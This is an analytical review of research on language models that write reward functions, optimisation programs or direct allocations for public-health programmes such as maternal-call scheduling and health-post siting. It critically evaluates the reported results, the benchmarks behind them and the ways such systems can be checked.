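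Both models' reward functions included criteria that weren't in the request, which can't be seen from the scores. Asked to prefer both young and elderly women, the model trained with ordinary DPO added points for the two youngest age bands and the oldest, then more points for low education and low income. The DPO-PRO model left out income and used a narrower definition of low education. Kim and colleagues rightly present this as the more cautious reading, but the request didn't mention education. In the DPO-PRO function, an engaged woman in her thirties who can't read earns 3 points and a young graduate earns 4, so the function prioritizes women by education as well as age.

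Fine-tuning mainly saves time. With reflection, the wait for a reward function grows in proportion to the number of mothers, because the software simulates all of them for each candidate. The fine-tuned model takes the same time however many mothers there are. But building its training data took 3,800 simulated functions and 95,000 questions to the judge. The 2024 method simulates four functions per request, so it would take 950 requests to simulate as many. A single programme that changes its priorities a few times a year would never make that many requests, though several programmes could share one model. Staff would also be wise to simulate any new function before using it, which brings back part of the wait. For most non-profits, then, privacy seems a better reason for fine-tuning than saving time or computation.

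### Differences from one run to the next

A language model can write a different reward function each time it gets the same request. Cardenoso and Caarls measured how much this matters in robot control. They ran both Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times on each of five tasks, using a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano. LEARN-Opt works from a written description of the task and creates its own score. They then trained robots on each run's final reward function with new random seeds, and compared them with robots trained on the simulator's hand-written function.

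| Task and measure | Hand-written | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid robot, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Hovering, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
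| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |

On all five tasks, the average run of either system was worse than the hand-written function, but the best of ten runs was usually better. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that people should run such systems several times and keep the best result. They also tried LEARN-Opt with larger and newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average run was still worse than the hand-written function in almost every case.

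It is easy to pick the best of ten runs when each has a speed or distance to compare. An allocation programme has no such number, and individual runs may also be less reliable without one. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt a human-defined score to use during its search, the four-legged robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41.

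Robot rewards are more complicated than an allocation reward, which can be one line of code using a few characteristics, so the variation may well be smaller in allocation than in robotics. Behari and colleagues' results suggest that it still isn't negligible. For the request to favour women with low education, the standard error after reflection was 0.058 even with 200 runs, which implies that single runs differed widely. Some of those differences come from the sampling of mothers and the training of the allocation rule rather than from the reward function.

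Even without a score, ARMMAN's staff could still use repeated runs to check whether their request is clear. If ten runs on the same request all favour the same women, the wording is probably clear enough, and the staff can move on to choosing the weight. If one run favours women who share a phone and another favours teenagers, the staff need to rewrite the request before comparing the functions.

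## Balancing several requests and keeping the original objective

The goal "Prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers" contains a conflict because the number of calls is fixed, so a call to one group often means one fewer for the other. In the Decision-Language Model, the language model settles this conflict when it compares the tables of results and picks the better candidate. Verma and colleagues tested this approach in *Balancing Act* and found two faults.

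When asked to favour two groups, the model often picked a reward function even though another candidate in the same batch was better for both. Across 12 such requests, one group's engagement rose by 11.5% on average and the other's fell by 5.3%, compared with the default reward. Even when the model picked a Pareto-optimal function, that function sometimes heavily favoured one group and sometimes the other.

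The second fault is unintended shift, a change in who benefits along a characteristic that the request didn't mention. In one run, where the request was to prioritise low-income mothers, their engagement rose but engagement among highly educated mothers fell. Some managers would accept that, but the request gave them no reason to expect it.

### The Social Choice Language Model

Verma and colleagues respond by letting the language model write the candidates and having separate software choose between them. They released the Social Choice Language Model in 2024 and published it in 2025. It works in three stages:

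1. **Generator.** The language model writes four reward functions in each of five rounds, much as in the older method. The software keeps all 20.
2. **Scorer.** The software splits the request into clauses, such as "prioritise low-income mothers", and gives every candidate a score on every clause.
3. **Welfare function.** The user chooses how to combine the scores: by their sum, their product or the smallest of them. These are the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian p-means. The candidate with the highest combined score wins.

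The name comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and here the clauses take the place of the people.

The scorer has two versions. The simulator version runs the older method on one clause alone to get a reward function for that clause. It simulates the calls that each of the 20 candidates would produce and adds up the points they earn under that function. The score is the percentage change from the default reward. In the other version, which needs less compute, a language model reads each candidate and its results and rates the match with the clause from 1 to 5.

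The test simulated 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week and Gemini Pro as the language model. ARMMAN's records supplied the women's characteristics and their behaviour without calls. The effects of the calls were invented, because real calls are too rare to give good estimates. In all three datasets, calls worked better on women with low incomes and on older and more educated women. The results could differ in a population that responds differently to calls.

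| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Smaller of the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| One function, no search | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Older method | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulator scores, sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Simulator scores, product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulator scores, smallest | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Language-model scores, sum | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Language-model scores, product | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Language-model scores, smallest | 8.2% | −1.6% |

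With simulator scores, both groups gained on average whichever welfare function the user chose. Verma and colleagues say the version with language-model scores also beats the older method. It does so on the sum of the changes in two of three cases, but on the smaller change only with the egalitarian function.

The egalitarian function is meant to protect whichever group gains less. With simulator scores, it produced about half the total gain of the utilitarian function and did not improve the smaller gain, possibly because the scorer and the final evaluation define the groups differently. The evaluation counts only women in the most extreme bracket, whereas the reward function behind each score can use whatever brackets the language model chose. When the evaluation counted the two most extreme brackets, the smaller change was 0.3% with the egalitarian function and −1.2% with the utilitarian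 one, so the egalitarian function did give some protection under that definition.

The definition of "low" and "high" also affects whether there is any gain. When three brackets count as "low" or "high", the best sum in the table drops from 21.5% to −3.4%. The simulator versions still beat the older method, as the researchers say, but none of them still helps the favoured groups. Three brackets can cover most of the population. In one set of the paper's results, the three lowest income brackets account for 85% of all engagement. A group that large can hardly gain when total engagement falls, as it did in these tests.

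### Asking for no side effects

Users can add clauses about what should stay the same. Verma and colleagues tried this with the 12 two-part requests and six that named a single group. For every characteristic that a request didn't mention, they added a clause asking for as little shift as possible.

| Method | Gain for the favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, request only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
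| Older method, with the extra clauses | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model, request only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with the extra clauses | 15.4% | 0.099 |

In the older method, the extra clauses removed the whole gain and barely reduced the shift. The language model received an instruction not to change the distribution drastically, along with the results under the default reward. It had to compare 19 rows of numbers for each candidate with 19 rows for the default, while also judging how well the candidate met the original request. The Social Choice Language Model instead uses software to calculate the shift directly.

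The calculation uses the earth mover's distance, which treats two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. Work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Suppose women with low, middle and high education have 30%, 40% and 30% of the engaged weeks under the default reward, and 40%, 40% and 20% under a new one. Ten percentage points have to move two levels, so the distance is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. If the ten points had come from the middle level instead, the distance would be 0.10. Verma and colleagues don't give the units of their distances, so the drop from 0.316 to 0.099 is large but can't be converted into a number of women.

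The measure compares one characteristic at a time, so it can miss some shifts. If calls move from older to younger women among those who can't read, and from younger to older women among graduates, the totals for each age and each education level can stay the same. The distance would then be zero, even though older women who can't read would receive fewer calls.

The gain for the favoured groups unexpectedly rose from 13.1% to 15.4% when the software had more to balance. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the extra clauses may also have screened out candidate functions based on a misreading of the request. In one example from the paper, the model was asked to focus on young mothers but wrote a function that gives points only for women who left school between the sixth and ninth grades, apparently because it picked the wrong column. This function would probably shift engagement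 between education levels, so it would score lower under a clause about education.

The scaling of the scores also affects which candidate wins. A score on a priority clause is a proportional change, such as 0.30 for a 30% gain, while scores on shift clauses run from 0 for the worst of the 20 candidates to 1 for the best. Suppose candidate X raises low-income mothers' engagement by 30% but shifts education the most, and candidate Y raises it by 5% and shifts education the least. X's scores add up to 0.30 and Y's to 1.05, so Y wins easily, even though nobody decided that avoiding the shift mattered that much. Users can give each clause a weight, but the meaning of a weight on a 0-to-1 score depends on how far apart the best and worst of these 20 candidates are. Questions about importance that don't mention ranges have the same problem.

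A user can also add a clause asking for the highest total engagement. Without that clause, the Social Choice Language Model lowered the total by 5.4%. With it, the loss fell to 3.9%, but the favoured groups' gain also fell, from 13.1% to 8.9%. When the researchers also included the clauses on shifts, the loss was still 3.9% and the gain was 11.5%.

### Negative and noisy scores

The formula for p-means requires positive numbers, but a simulator score is negative whenever a candidate leaves a group worse off than the default reward does. The sum and the smallest score still work with negative numbers, but the product doesn't. A candidate that changes two groups' engagement by −10% and −20% has a product of 0.02, while one that raises both by 10% has a product of 0.01, so the software would rank the candidate that harms both groups higher. The product also fails with shift scores, because the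 worst candidate on a clause scored this way gets exactly 0, which makes its product 0 however well it scores on the other clauses.

Neither the 2024 version nor the published one explains how the software handles this. It may multiply ratios to the default instead of changes, using 1.10 for a 10% gain and 0.90 for a 10% loss. That would keep the numbers positive, but it would also make the product behave almost like the sum. For example, a candidate with changes of +30% and −5% has both a higher sum (25% against 20%) and a higher product of ratios (1.235 against 1.21) than one with +10% and +10%. This would fit the results, in which the two functions performed almost identically. If so, a manager who chose the product to get a balanced result would get something close to the sum.

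Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on the welfare lost to noisy scores. If every score lies between α and 1/α times its true value, for some α between 0 and 1, then the chosen candidate's true welfare is at most a fraction 1 − α² below the best candidate's. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. Suppose the best candidate has a true welfare of 100 but its scores are all 10% too low, so it appears to be worth 90. A candidate with a true welfare of 81 also appears to be worth 90 if its scores are all too high by a factor of 1/0.9. The software might then choose the second candidate and lose 19%. The proof works for every p-mean because multiplying all the scores by a number multiplies the mean by the same number.

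The bound is less reassuring for scores that measure a change from the default. Suppose the default earns 1,000 points on a clause and a candidate truly earns 1,020, a gain of 2%. An error of about 1% in the simulated total could make the gain look like 1% or 3%. The score could then be half its true value, so α is 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 75%. If the true gain were 0.5%, the same error could turn it into a loss, and the bound wouldn't apply.

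The proof also doesn't cover a clause that the system consistently misreads. The same language model writes both the candidates and the reward function behind each simulator score. If it interprets "young mothers" as women with a certain level of schooling in both places, the wrong candidate gets an excellent, noise-free score. The researchers' evaluation avoids this error by defining the groups independently, but a programme using the system would have to check the scoring functions as well as the winning candidate.

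### Keeping the old objective and adding a bonus

All the systems described so far replace the default reward. Xiong and Tambe object that an organisation may have spent years refining its objective, and that a reward function written from one sentence may not preserve what the old one achieved. Their system, VORTEX, keeps the old reward function and has a language model write an additional term, called a shaping reward.

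In their maternal-health simulation, the shaping reward consists of six numbers, for high and low income, high and low education, and older and younger age. Whenever the planner calls a woman, it earns the three numbers that apply to her, on top of the usual reward. (Some of the paper's formulas add them whether or not she gets a call. That would have no effect, since the planner would collect the same bonus either way, and the instructions to the language model say that the bonus applies only to calls.)

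A weight on engagement multiplies a woman's Whittle index, while a bonus for a call is added to it. Mother A had an index of 0.96 and mother B 0.40, so B overtakes A if calling B earns a bonus of more than 0.56. A bonus can also raise the index of a woman whose engagement doesn't depend on calls, which no weight can do. It therefore suits a goal such as "make sure these women hear from us". But the planner earns the bonus even when the call achieves nothing.

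VORTEX works in rounds and never requires the user to state a weight. The language model proposes the six numbers, and a standard solver finds the best allocation rule for the old reward plus the bonuses. After a simulation, the software compares the total reward and the favoured group's share of calls with the previous round. It adds a short written comment on the comparison to the prompt, and the model then proposes new numbers.

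### Small bonuses and large shifts

Low-income mothers received 75% of the calls after a request to "slightly prefer" them, although the target was 50%. Yet the instructions advise the model to keep each number between about −0.02 and +0.02, which is small compared with the 0.8 points a round that an engaged mother earns and the 0.2 that an unengaged mother earns.

The design of the simulation probably explains why such small bonuses had such a large effect. It has eight types of mother, with 100 identical women in each. When two types differ only in income, a call raises an unengaged woman's chance of engaging by the same amount in both. High-income women rank higher mainly because they are more likely to stay engaged afterwards. The two income groups are therefore close in the ranking, and a small bonus can reverse their order. When it does, every woman of that type in the same state moves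 at once, as in the 100-call example. A real population with more variety should respond more gradually.

Keeping the old reward function in the total doesn't protect it, because a large enough bonus would outweigh it, but capping the bonuses would guarantee a limit on the loss. If the highest bonus for any woman is 0.03 points above the lowest, then with 400 calls, changing who gets called can add at most 400 × 0.03 = 12 bonus points a round. A solver that finds the best total would never lose more of the old reward than it gains in bonuses, so the loss is at most 12 points a round. Xiong and Tambe report a total of about 432 points under the old reward, apparently per round, so the loss would be under 3%. In VORTEX, the size limit is only advice in a prompt, so a programme that wanted this protection would have to enforce the limit in software.

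### The convergence theorem

Xiong and Tambe instead offer a theorem that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal balance between the old objective and the request under three assumptions. The solver must find the best allocation rule, the measure of mismatch with the request must be convex, and the written feedback must be a nearly unbiased estimate of a gradient. A gradient shows how much to raise or lower each of the six numbers to improve the balance fastest. "Unbiased" means that errors in the feedback cancel out over many rounds.

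Readers can check the last assumption against a log printed in the paper. The request was to favour older mothers, with a target of 50% of the calls.

| | Bonus for older / younger mothers | Older mothers' share of calls | Total under the old reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | none | 47.6% | 8,574 |
| Round 1 | +0.02 / −0.01 | 53.3% | 8,511 |
| Round 2 | +0.02 / −0.01 | 54.0% | 8,497 |

The feedback after the first round reported that the target had been met but still recommended a higher bonus for older mothers to reach 50%. The language model proposed the same numbers again, so the second round's changes must be random variation. The feedback nevertheless reported them as results and repeated the recommendation. Feedback that recommends an increase whether the result is above or below the target has a consistent bias, which more rounds wouldn't cancel out.

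The theory behind the method is better than this. It includes a formula that bases a group's bonus on the gap between its current share and the target, so a group well above its target would lose its advantage. A few lines of ordinary code could apply that formula once someone chooses the target. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to adjust the weights to meet numerical targets. In a simulated task for mobile units, a model that started with one weight 500 times too high took 5.2 rounds on average to meet the stated requirements.

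The proof also requires the steps between rounds to shrink at a certain rate, but nothing makes a language model do that. It also includes the incorrect claim that raising a group's bonus raises the total under the *old* reward, at a rate equal to the number of calls the group gets. That rule applies to the sum of the old reward and the bonuses. Starting from the best allocation for the old reward, adding a bonus cannot raise the old total, and in the log that total fell by 63 points.

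Calls in this simulation move in blocks, so a small change in a bonus usually has no effect unless it reorders two types of mother. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a method that stops where the gradient is zero could stop nearly anywhere.

Even a sound proof would guarantee little, because a policy can be Pareto-optimal whether it ignores the request or follows it however much that harms the original objective. The experiments are better evidence for VORTEX than the theorem is. Over five rounds, VORTEX's total reward dropped at first and then stayed steady, while the Decision-Language Model's total swung widely and at one point collapsed.

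### Choosing health posts in Ethiopia

The planner that Trabelsi describes for Ethiopia's health posts protects the original objective with a rule in the software, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how good the language model's suggestions are. The objective is the number of people within two hours' walk of an upgraded post, which can offer services such as childbirth care.

The planner divides the work between a greedy algorithm and a language model:

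1. The greedy algorithm picks sites by coverage alone.
2. The language model reads the resulting number of sites per district along with the experts' written advice, and moves one or two sites between districts.
3. The algorithm picks specific sites again, guided by the new district numbers.
4. The language model reviews the changes in coverage and in the district numbers, and the cycle repeats.

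Two settings, α and β, limit how far the third step can follow the language model. For the first fraction α of the picks, the algorithm takes the best site that fits the district plan only if it adds at least β times as many people as the best site anywhere. Suppose the best site anywhere would add 10,000 people and the best one in the planned districts would add 4,000. If β is 0.5, the site in the planned districts would have to add at least 5,000, so the algorithm overrides the plan. After those picks, it always follows the plan.

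Coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − exp(−αβ) of the best possible with b sites. Adding all b sites from the best solution would close the whole gap between current and best possible coverage, so at least one of them must close 1/b of it or more. A protected pick is at least β times as good as the best available site, so it closes at least β/b of the gap. After αb protected picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − β/b)^(αb) of the original, which is never more than exp(−αβ). Later picks can't reduce coverage, so the bound still holds.

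The table shows the guarantee for β = 1 and 20 sites, the number in the experiments' prompt for generating advice.

| α | Protected picks | Guaranteed share of the best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 63.2% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 39.3% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 22.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

To guarantee half of the best possible coverage, a ministry would have to protect 14 of the 20 picks. No setting guarantees more than about 63%, though greedy methods usually do much better than their worst case. Because α and β are multiplied, setting α to 1 and β to 0.5 gives the same 39.3% guarantee as the second row. With those values, though, every site has to be at least half as good as the best available one, whereas in the second row ten picks are the best available and the other ten could be anywhere in the planned districts.

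Trabelsi tested the planner on three regions, Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz. In the main experiment, the language model received feedback on the changes either as numbers or as written criticism, which a separate query produced from those numbers. Written feedback led to a closer match with the advice in all three regions, while numerical feedback led to slightly higher coverage. Trabelsi reports that both versions met the coverage guarantee, but the experiment set α to 0, which makes the guarantee 0%, so any choice of sites would meet it.

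A second experiment varied α. Higher values generally gave more coverage and a weaker match with the advice, as intended, though in Afar protecting a quarter of the picks made little difference to coverage. These results are more useful to a ministry than the guarantee because they show roughly how much following the advice reduces coverage in a particular region.

Trabelsi defends the loss of coverage by arguing that experts know things the coverage count leaves out, such as which districts are in poor health. That may well be true in practice, but in these experiments Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the 20 sentences of advice, posing as four experts who contradict one another, and the function that scored the match. The sentences contained no local knowledge that could justify leaving people without a clinic nearby.

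The planner can also handle a budget that arrives year by year. The number of sites from earlier years becomes the minimum for each district, and the guarantee still holds for the combined budget. The language model sometimes proposed fewer sites than the minimum, especially when the minimums were high, even though the prompt described this constraint as critical. The software prompts the model again when this happens.

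### What each method leaves to the user

| Method | What it protects | What the user still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Social Choice Language Model | Whatever the clauses mention, as far as the 20 candidates allow | Which clauses to include, how much each one counts, which welfare function to use, and whether the scoring functions read the request correctly |
| VORTEX | The old reward, but only if the bonuses stay small | The target share, a cap on the bonuses, and when to stop |
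| Ethiopian planner | A minimum level of coverage, if α and β are above zero | α and β, whose advice to include, and what to do when the advice conflicts |

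## Letting the model write the whole optimisation problem, or allocate directly

In the systems described so far, people define most of the problem in advance, and a language model writes only a reward function, a few bonuses or a plan for each district. This doesn't work for some requests, such as "No village gets more than two visits a week", which is a limit that a reward for engagement can't guarantee. A language model can instead write the whole problem, including its variables, objective and limits, and a standard solver can then find the best answer. The model can also choose the recipients itself, without writing an optimisation problem.

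Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, propose having a model turn instructions from field staff into limits and rewards. Staff would then choose from a small set of the resulting allocations. The paper includes no test of this proposal.

### From a sentence to an integer program

Suppose the request is "no village gets more than two visits a week; serve the least-educated first", and a health worker has six mothers on her list but can make only four home visits this week. The figures are invented.

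| Mother | Village | Schooling | Rise in chance of engaging if visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 0.20 |
| 2 | A | None | 0.15 |
| 3 | A | None | 0.10 |
| 4 | B | None | 0.05 |
| 5 | B | Secondary | 0.30 |
| 6 | C | Secondary | 0.25 |

Let xᵢ be 1 if the worker visits mother i and 0 if she doesn't. Let gᵢ be the number in the last column, and let eᵢ be 1 for a mother with no schooling and 0 for the others. The integer program is:

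- Maximise the sum of (gᵢ + 5eᵢ)xᵢ over the six mothers.
- Village limits: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2, x₄ + x₅ ≤ 2 and x₆ ≤ 2.
- Weekly budget: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ ≤ 4.

The 5 puts schooling first. Four visits can add at most four engaged mothers, so no gain in engagement can outweigh visiting one more mother without schooling. The solver picks mothers 1, 2, 4 and 5, for a total of 15.70.

This program contains two interpretations. It counts a "visit" as a visit to one mother, but if the manager meant a trip to the village, the worker could see all three mothers in village A on one visit. It also treats "first" as a strict order, although another reader might have used a moderate weight.

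Small slips in the mathematics can matter as much as the wording. Kong and colleagues give an example of a reward that a model might write: 1 point for engagement plus 3 points for being in one of the two lowest education groups. Read literally, this gives a woman with little schooling the 3 points whether or not she is engaged. A call can't affect those points, so the calls would go to the same women as before. The example is probably shorthand, but a solver would run it without reporting an error.

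### Programs that solve a different problem

Suppose the model omits the village limits. The program still runs, and the solver returns an optimal plan to visit mothers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Village A gets three visits, and the total rises from 15.70 to 20.50, so the faulty program looks better than the correct one.

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure, meaning that the code runs and returns a feasible solution to the wrong problem. They wrote 190 retail stock-planning problems in which limits on storage, shelf life and delivery times interact. In the worst case, models got feasible solutions to 91.1% of the problems but formulated only 0.5% correctly.

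A program can also be too strict. If the model encoded "no more than two" as "fewer than two", the worker would visit mothers 1, 4 and 6 and leave her fourth visit unused. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) explains that the answer from an over-constrained program can satisfy every real rule and still be worse than the best one. Staff would probably take longer to notice the unused visit than a third visit to village A.

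Getting more programs to run doesn't solve this. ReLoop makes the model work through each problem in stages, repairs code that crashes, and tests how the answer responds to changes in the data. With the strongest model Lian and colleagues tried, the share of correct programs rose from 22.6% to 31.1%, and the share that ran rose from 72.1% to 100%. The share that ran but were wrong therefore rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. In *PEARL* (2026), training a model to work with a solver similarly changed its most common failure from code that couldn't run to code that ran with the wrong mathematics. This change has a drawback for an organisation without a specialist, because a crash at least shows that something is wrong.

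### Accuracy and faulty test sets

Research on this task grew quickly after NL4Opt, a 2022 competition built on short word problems. OptiMUS, from 2024, splits the work between language models in separate roles, such as formulating the problem and writing the code. ORLM instead fine-tunes a small open model on artificial problems. The later *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen et al.) trains a model with feedback from the solver and reports that the model beats OpenAI's o3 on most tests. *OptiMind* (2025) gives small models hints based on common errors in each type of problem.

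Most tests run the generated program and compare its optimal value with a recorded answer. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, had 11 experts look for errors in seven test sets, with at least three people checking each error. They found contradictory descriptions, missing or badly defined numbers, and wrong answers. They then removed the faulty problems and retested the methods whose code was fully open. The table compares their results with the best published scores listed in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026).

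| Test set | Problems | Faulty problems, at least | Best published score | Best open method on the cleaned set, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | 26.4% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| MAMO, easy | 652 | 8.1% | 96% | 94.4% |
| MAMO, complex | 211 | 23.7% | 85.8% | 59.5% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 54.0% | 57% | 42.9% |

The last two columns report different systems, and the systems in the last column used GPT-4o or a small open model, so cleaning doesn't account for the whole gap. But a quarter of the test problems are faulty, so either the system that scored 97.3% reproduced many wrong answers or its developers used a corrected version. Cleaning also leaves few problems to test on. *OptiSkill* (2026) keeps only 42 of IndustryOR's 100.

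Even checking a program against a correct answer key misses some errors. If mother 3 lived in village C, the best plan would be to visit mothers 1 to 4 with or without the village limits, so a program that lacked them would pass. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, put single errors into correct programs and found that 23.8% of these programs still gave the right value. A program without the village limits could work for months, then fail when three mothers without schooling lived in the same village.

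*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) therefore compares each program with a reference on several separate questions, including whether both allow the same decisions and rank them the same way. It tests three models on 173 problems, each in two formats.

| Model | Usable programs out of 346 | Usable programs that provably differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 334 | 49 (15%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 35 (22%) |
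| Qwen3.5 | 196 | 25 (13%) |

These percentages are minimums, because the software leaves a question open when it can't prove the answer. But some of the differences may never affect a decision.

An allocation programme also has to get its numbers from records, as with the last column of the table of mothers. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on problems where they have to derive or predict numbers from data. The best average score on any type of task was 0.77. All these tests assume that each problem has one right formulation, but "Serve the least-educated first" has several, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had understood what a manager meant.

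### Checking a program before anyone uses it

Software can check whether two versions of a problem, such as the written mathematics and the code, are equivalent. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to search for a decision that one version allows and the other forbids. If the mathematics had the village limits and the code didn't, the solver would find a plan that only the code allows, such as visiting mothers 1, 2 and 3. If it finds no such decision in either direction, it searches for two decisions that the versions' objectives rank differently. If it finds none, the versions are proven equivalent for those data.

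Across 3,034 problems, checking and repair raised the share of outputs with matching mathematics and code from 43.2% to 88.2%. But only 40.2% of all outputs both matched and had the right answer, up from 25.2%. More than half of the matching outputs were therefore wrong according to the answer key, which itself contains some errors. An output can match and still be wrong if the mathematics and the code leave out the same requirement. ORSMT can also check requirements against the original text, but only those it has translated into logic.

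Other checks work without a second version. Li and Hai compare them to the questions an experienced analyst asks about a junior colleague's model, such as whether doubling the budget makes the plan worse. In the visits example, a fifth visit should never lower the total, and with no visits the total should be zero. Their tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct programs. They caught 42.9% of missing limits when the software had a reference list of what the program should contain, and none when it didn't, because the tests could then only examine the limits the program already had.

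ReLoop tests for missing limits by cutting each limit to almost nothing and flagging the program if the answer changes by less than 5%. In Li and Hai's reconstruction, this caught 86.8% of missing limits but also flagged 54.9% of correct programs. In the example, the best plan has no visits to village C, so cutting that village's limit to zero changes nothing, and the test wrongly reports the limit as missing.

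A second language model can also review the programs. Li and Hai had DeepSeek-V4-flash vote five times on each program in a smaller sample. It flagged 93.2% of the faulty programs and 11.7% of the correct ones. This may be the most useful automatic check for a small organisation, as long as someone looks into each flagged program.

Staff can do two further checks themselves. One is to make up a small case like the six mothers, in which every rule affects the right answer, and work out that answer by hand. A missing village limit would show up if three mothers without schooling lived in one village, but not if they lived in separate villages. The other check is to have software describe the finished program in ordinary words, for example "at most four visits a week, with mothers who have no schooling first". A manager who can't read code could then see that the village rule is missing. The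 software must be given only the code, because a model that is also given the original request may just repeat it.

### Allocating without a written objective

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model that allocates the resource itself. The model assigns questions one at a time to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. Each question stands for a chance to work. The test uses 63 sequences of 50 questions, chosen so that the same recipients tend to do well throughout a sequence.

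Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on their length. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient gets. The overall score is the product of the two. The model receives both figures after every round and has to balance them. The evaluation covered 20 models and several simple rules.

| Allocator | Rank on a public chatbot leaderboard | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
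|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 25 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 2 | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | – | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: whoever has had fewest questions | – | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient so far | – | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that general ability is a poor guide to skill at allocation, and that most models are strongly utilitarian, favouring total output over equality. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. GPT-5-High's allocations were half as equal as random ones but only 36% as efficient as a simple rule's, so it gave up equality and gained little efficiency. The researchers' analysis suggests that efficiency was low because models high on the chatbot leaderboard relied more on recipients'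 initial ratings than on their performance.

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the two one-line rules in the table outscored all of them. The models date from 2025, and the comparison may be somewhat unfair to them because their prompts kept only the last three rounds, while the rules used results from the whole run.

The models' choices also depended on details of the prompt. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered the equality of its allocations from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised their efficiency. A programmer might make that change just to save money, without expecting it to affect who benefits. Threatening penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency by 6.26. The effect on equality ranged from a slight fall for DeepSeek-V3.1 to a rise of 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, so a manager who switched models couldn't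 predict what the same threat would do.

### What a written objective is worth

A reader of the code could spot the stray points for Gujarati speakers in Behari and colleagues' example. If a model picks the women directly, there is no scoring code to inspect, and the reasons it gives may not be what drove the choice. A written objective with a reliable solver gives the same total for the same data and keeps to two visits per village every week. A model that allocates directly may choose differently when run again, and software would have to check each list for broken limits.

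In return, a model can use details that no formula includes. A health worker's notes might record that a woman has lost her phone, or that her family objects to the calls. The benchmark doesn't test this advantage, because its recipients have only a label, a rating and a record of results. A better test for a public programme would give a model real case notes and compare its ranking with official priority scores, such as those for lung transplants, and with the judgement of experienced staff.

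A programme could get some of this benefit and keep its written objective by having the language model read the notes and fill in a few defined fields, such as "no working phone". The solver would use these fields like any other characteristic. Staff could then correct a mistake in one woman's record without working out why she was missing from the list. They would need to check the fields regularly. In one of Li and Hai's experiments, a small model labelled each number in a problem by its role, for example as a cost or a limit. Labelling mistakes caused about three-quarters of the 155 alarms that their tests raised about programs with the right answer.

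## Testing the objective in simulation and in the field

People can't tell who will get a call just by reading an objective, because that depends on how thousands of women respond. A programme therefore has to test a new objective on simulated women before using it to choose among real ones.

### A test procedure

A programme like ARMMAN's could test a new objective in six steps. "Stop" here means going back to fix something. Managers should set the limits in the third row before seeing any results, because it is easy to justify a loss afterwards.

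| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate from past records how people behave with and without a call | Staff have called too few of the favoured group to tell whether calls help them, or the simulator can't reproduce what happened under the old objective |
| 2. Run the old and new objectives on the same simulated population | Two runs of the same objective differ as much as the old and new ones do |
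| 3. Compare engaged weeks for each group and in total | The favoured group doesn't gain, or the total or another group loses more than the managers agreed to |
| 4. Vary the uncertain inputs | A plausible change turns the favoured group's gain into a loss, or makes a rejected objective the better one |
| 5. Try extreme budgets, then the real one | The objectives give different results when nobody or everybody gets a call, or the gain disappears at the real budget |
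| 6. Reword the request and repeat | Wordings that the staff consider equivalent favour different women |

The first step's check against past results is easy to skip. Comparing the simulator's results with real transplants by blood type might have exposed its error before the American lung score took effect.

In the second step, the software should use the same random numbers for both objectives. A simulated woman who gets the same calls in both runs then behaves identically, so every difference between the runs comes from the calls that changed. Several runs are still necessary. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues averaged ten random runs for each simulated population and used five populations per dataset.

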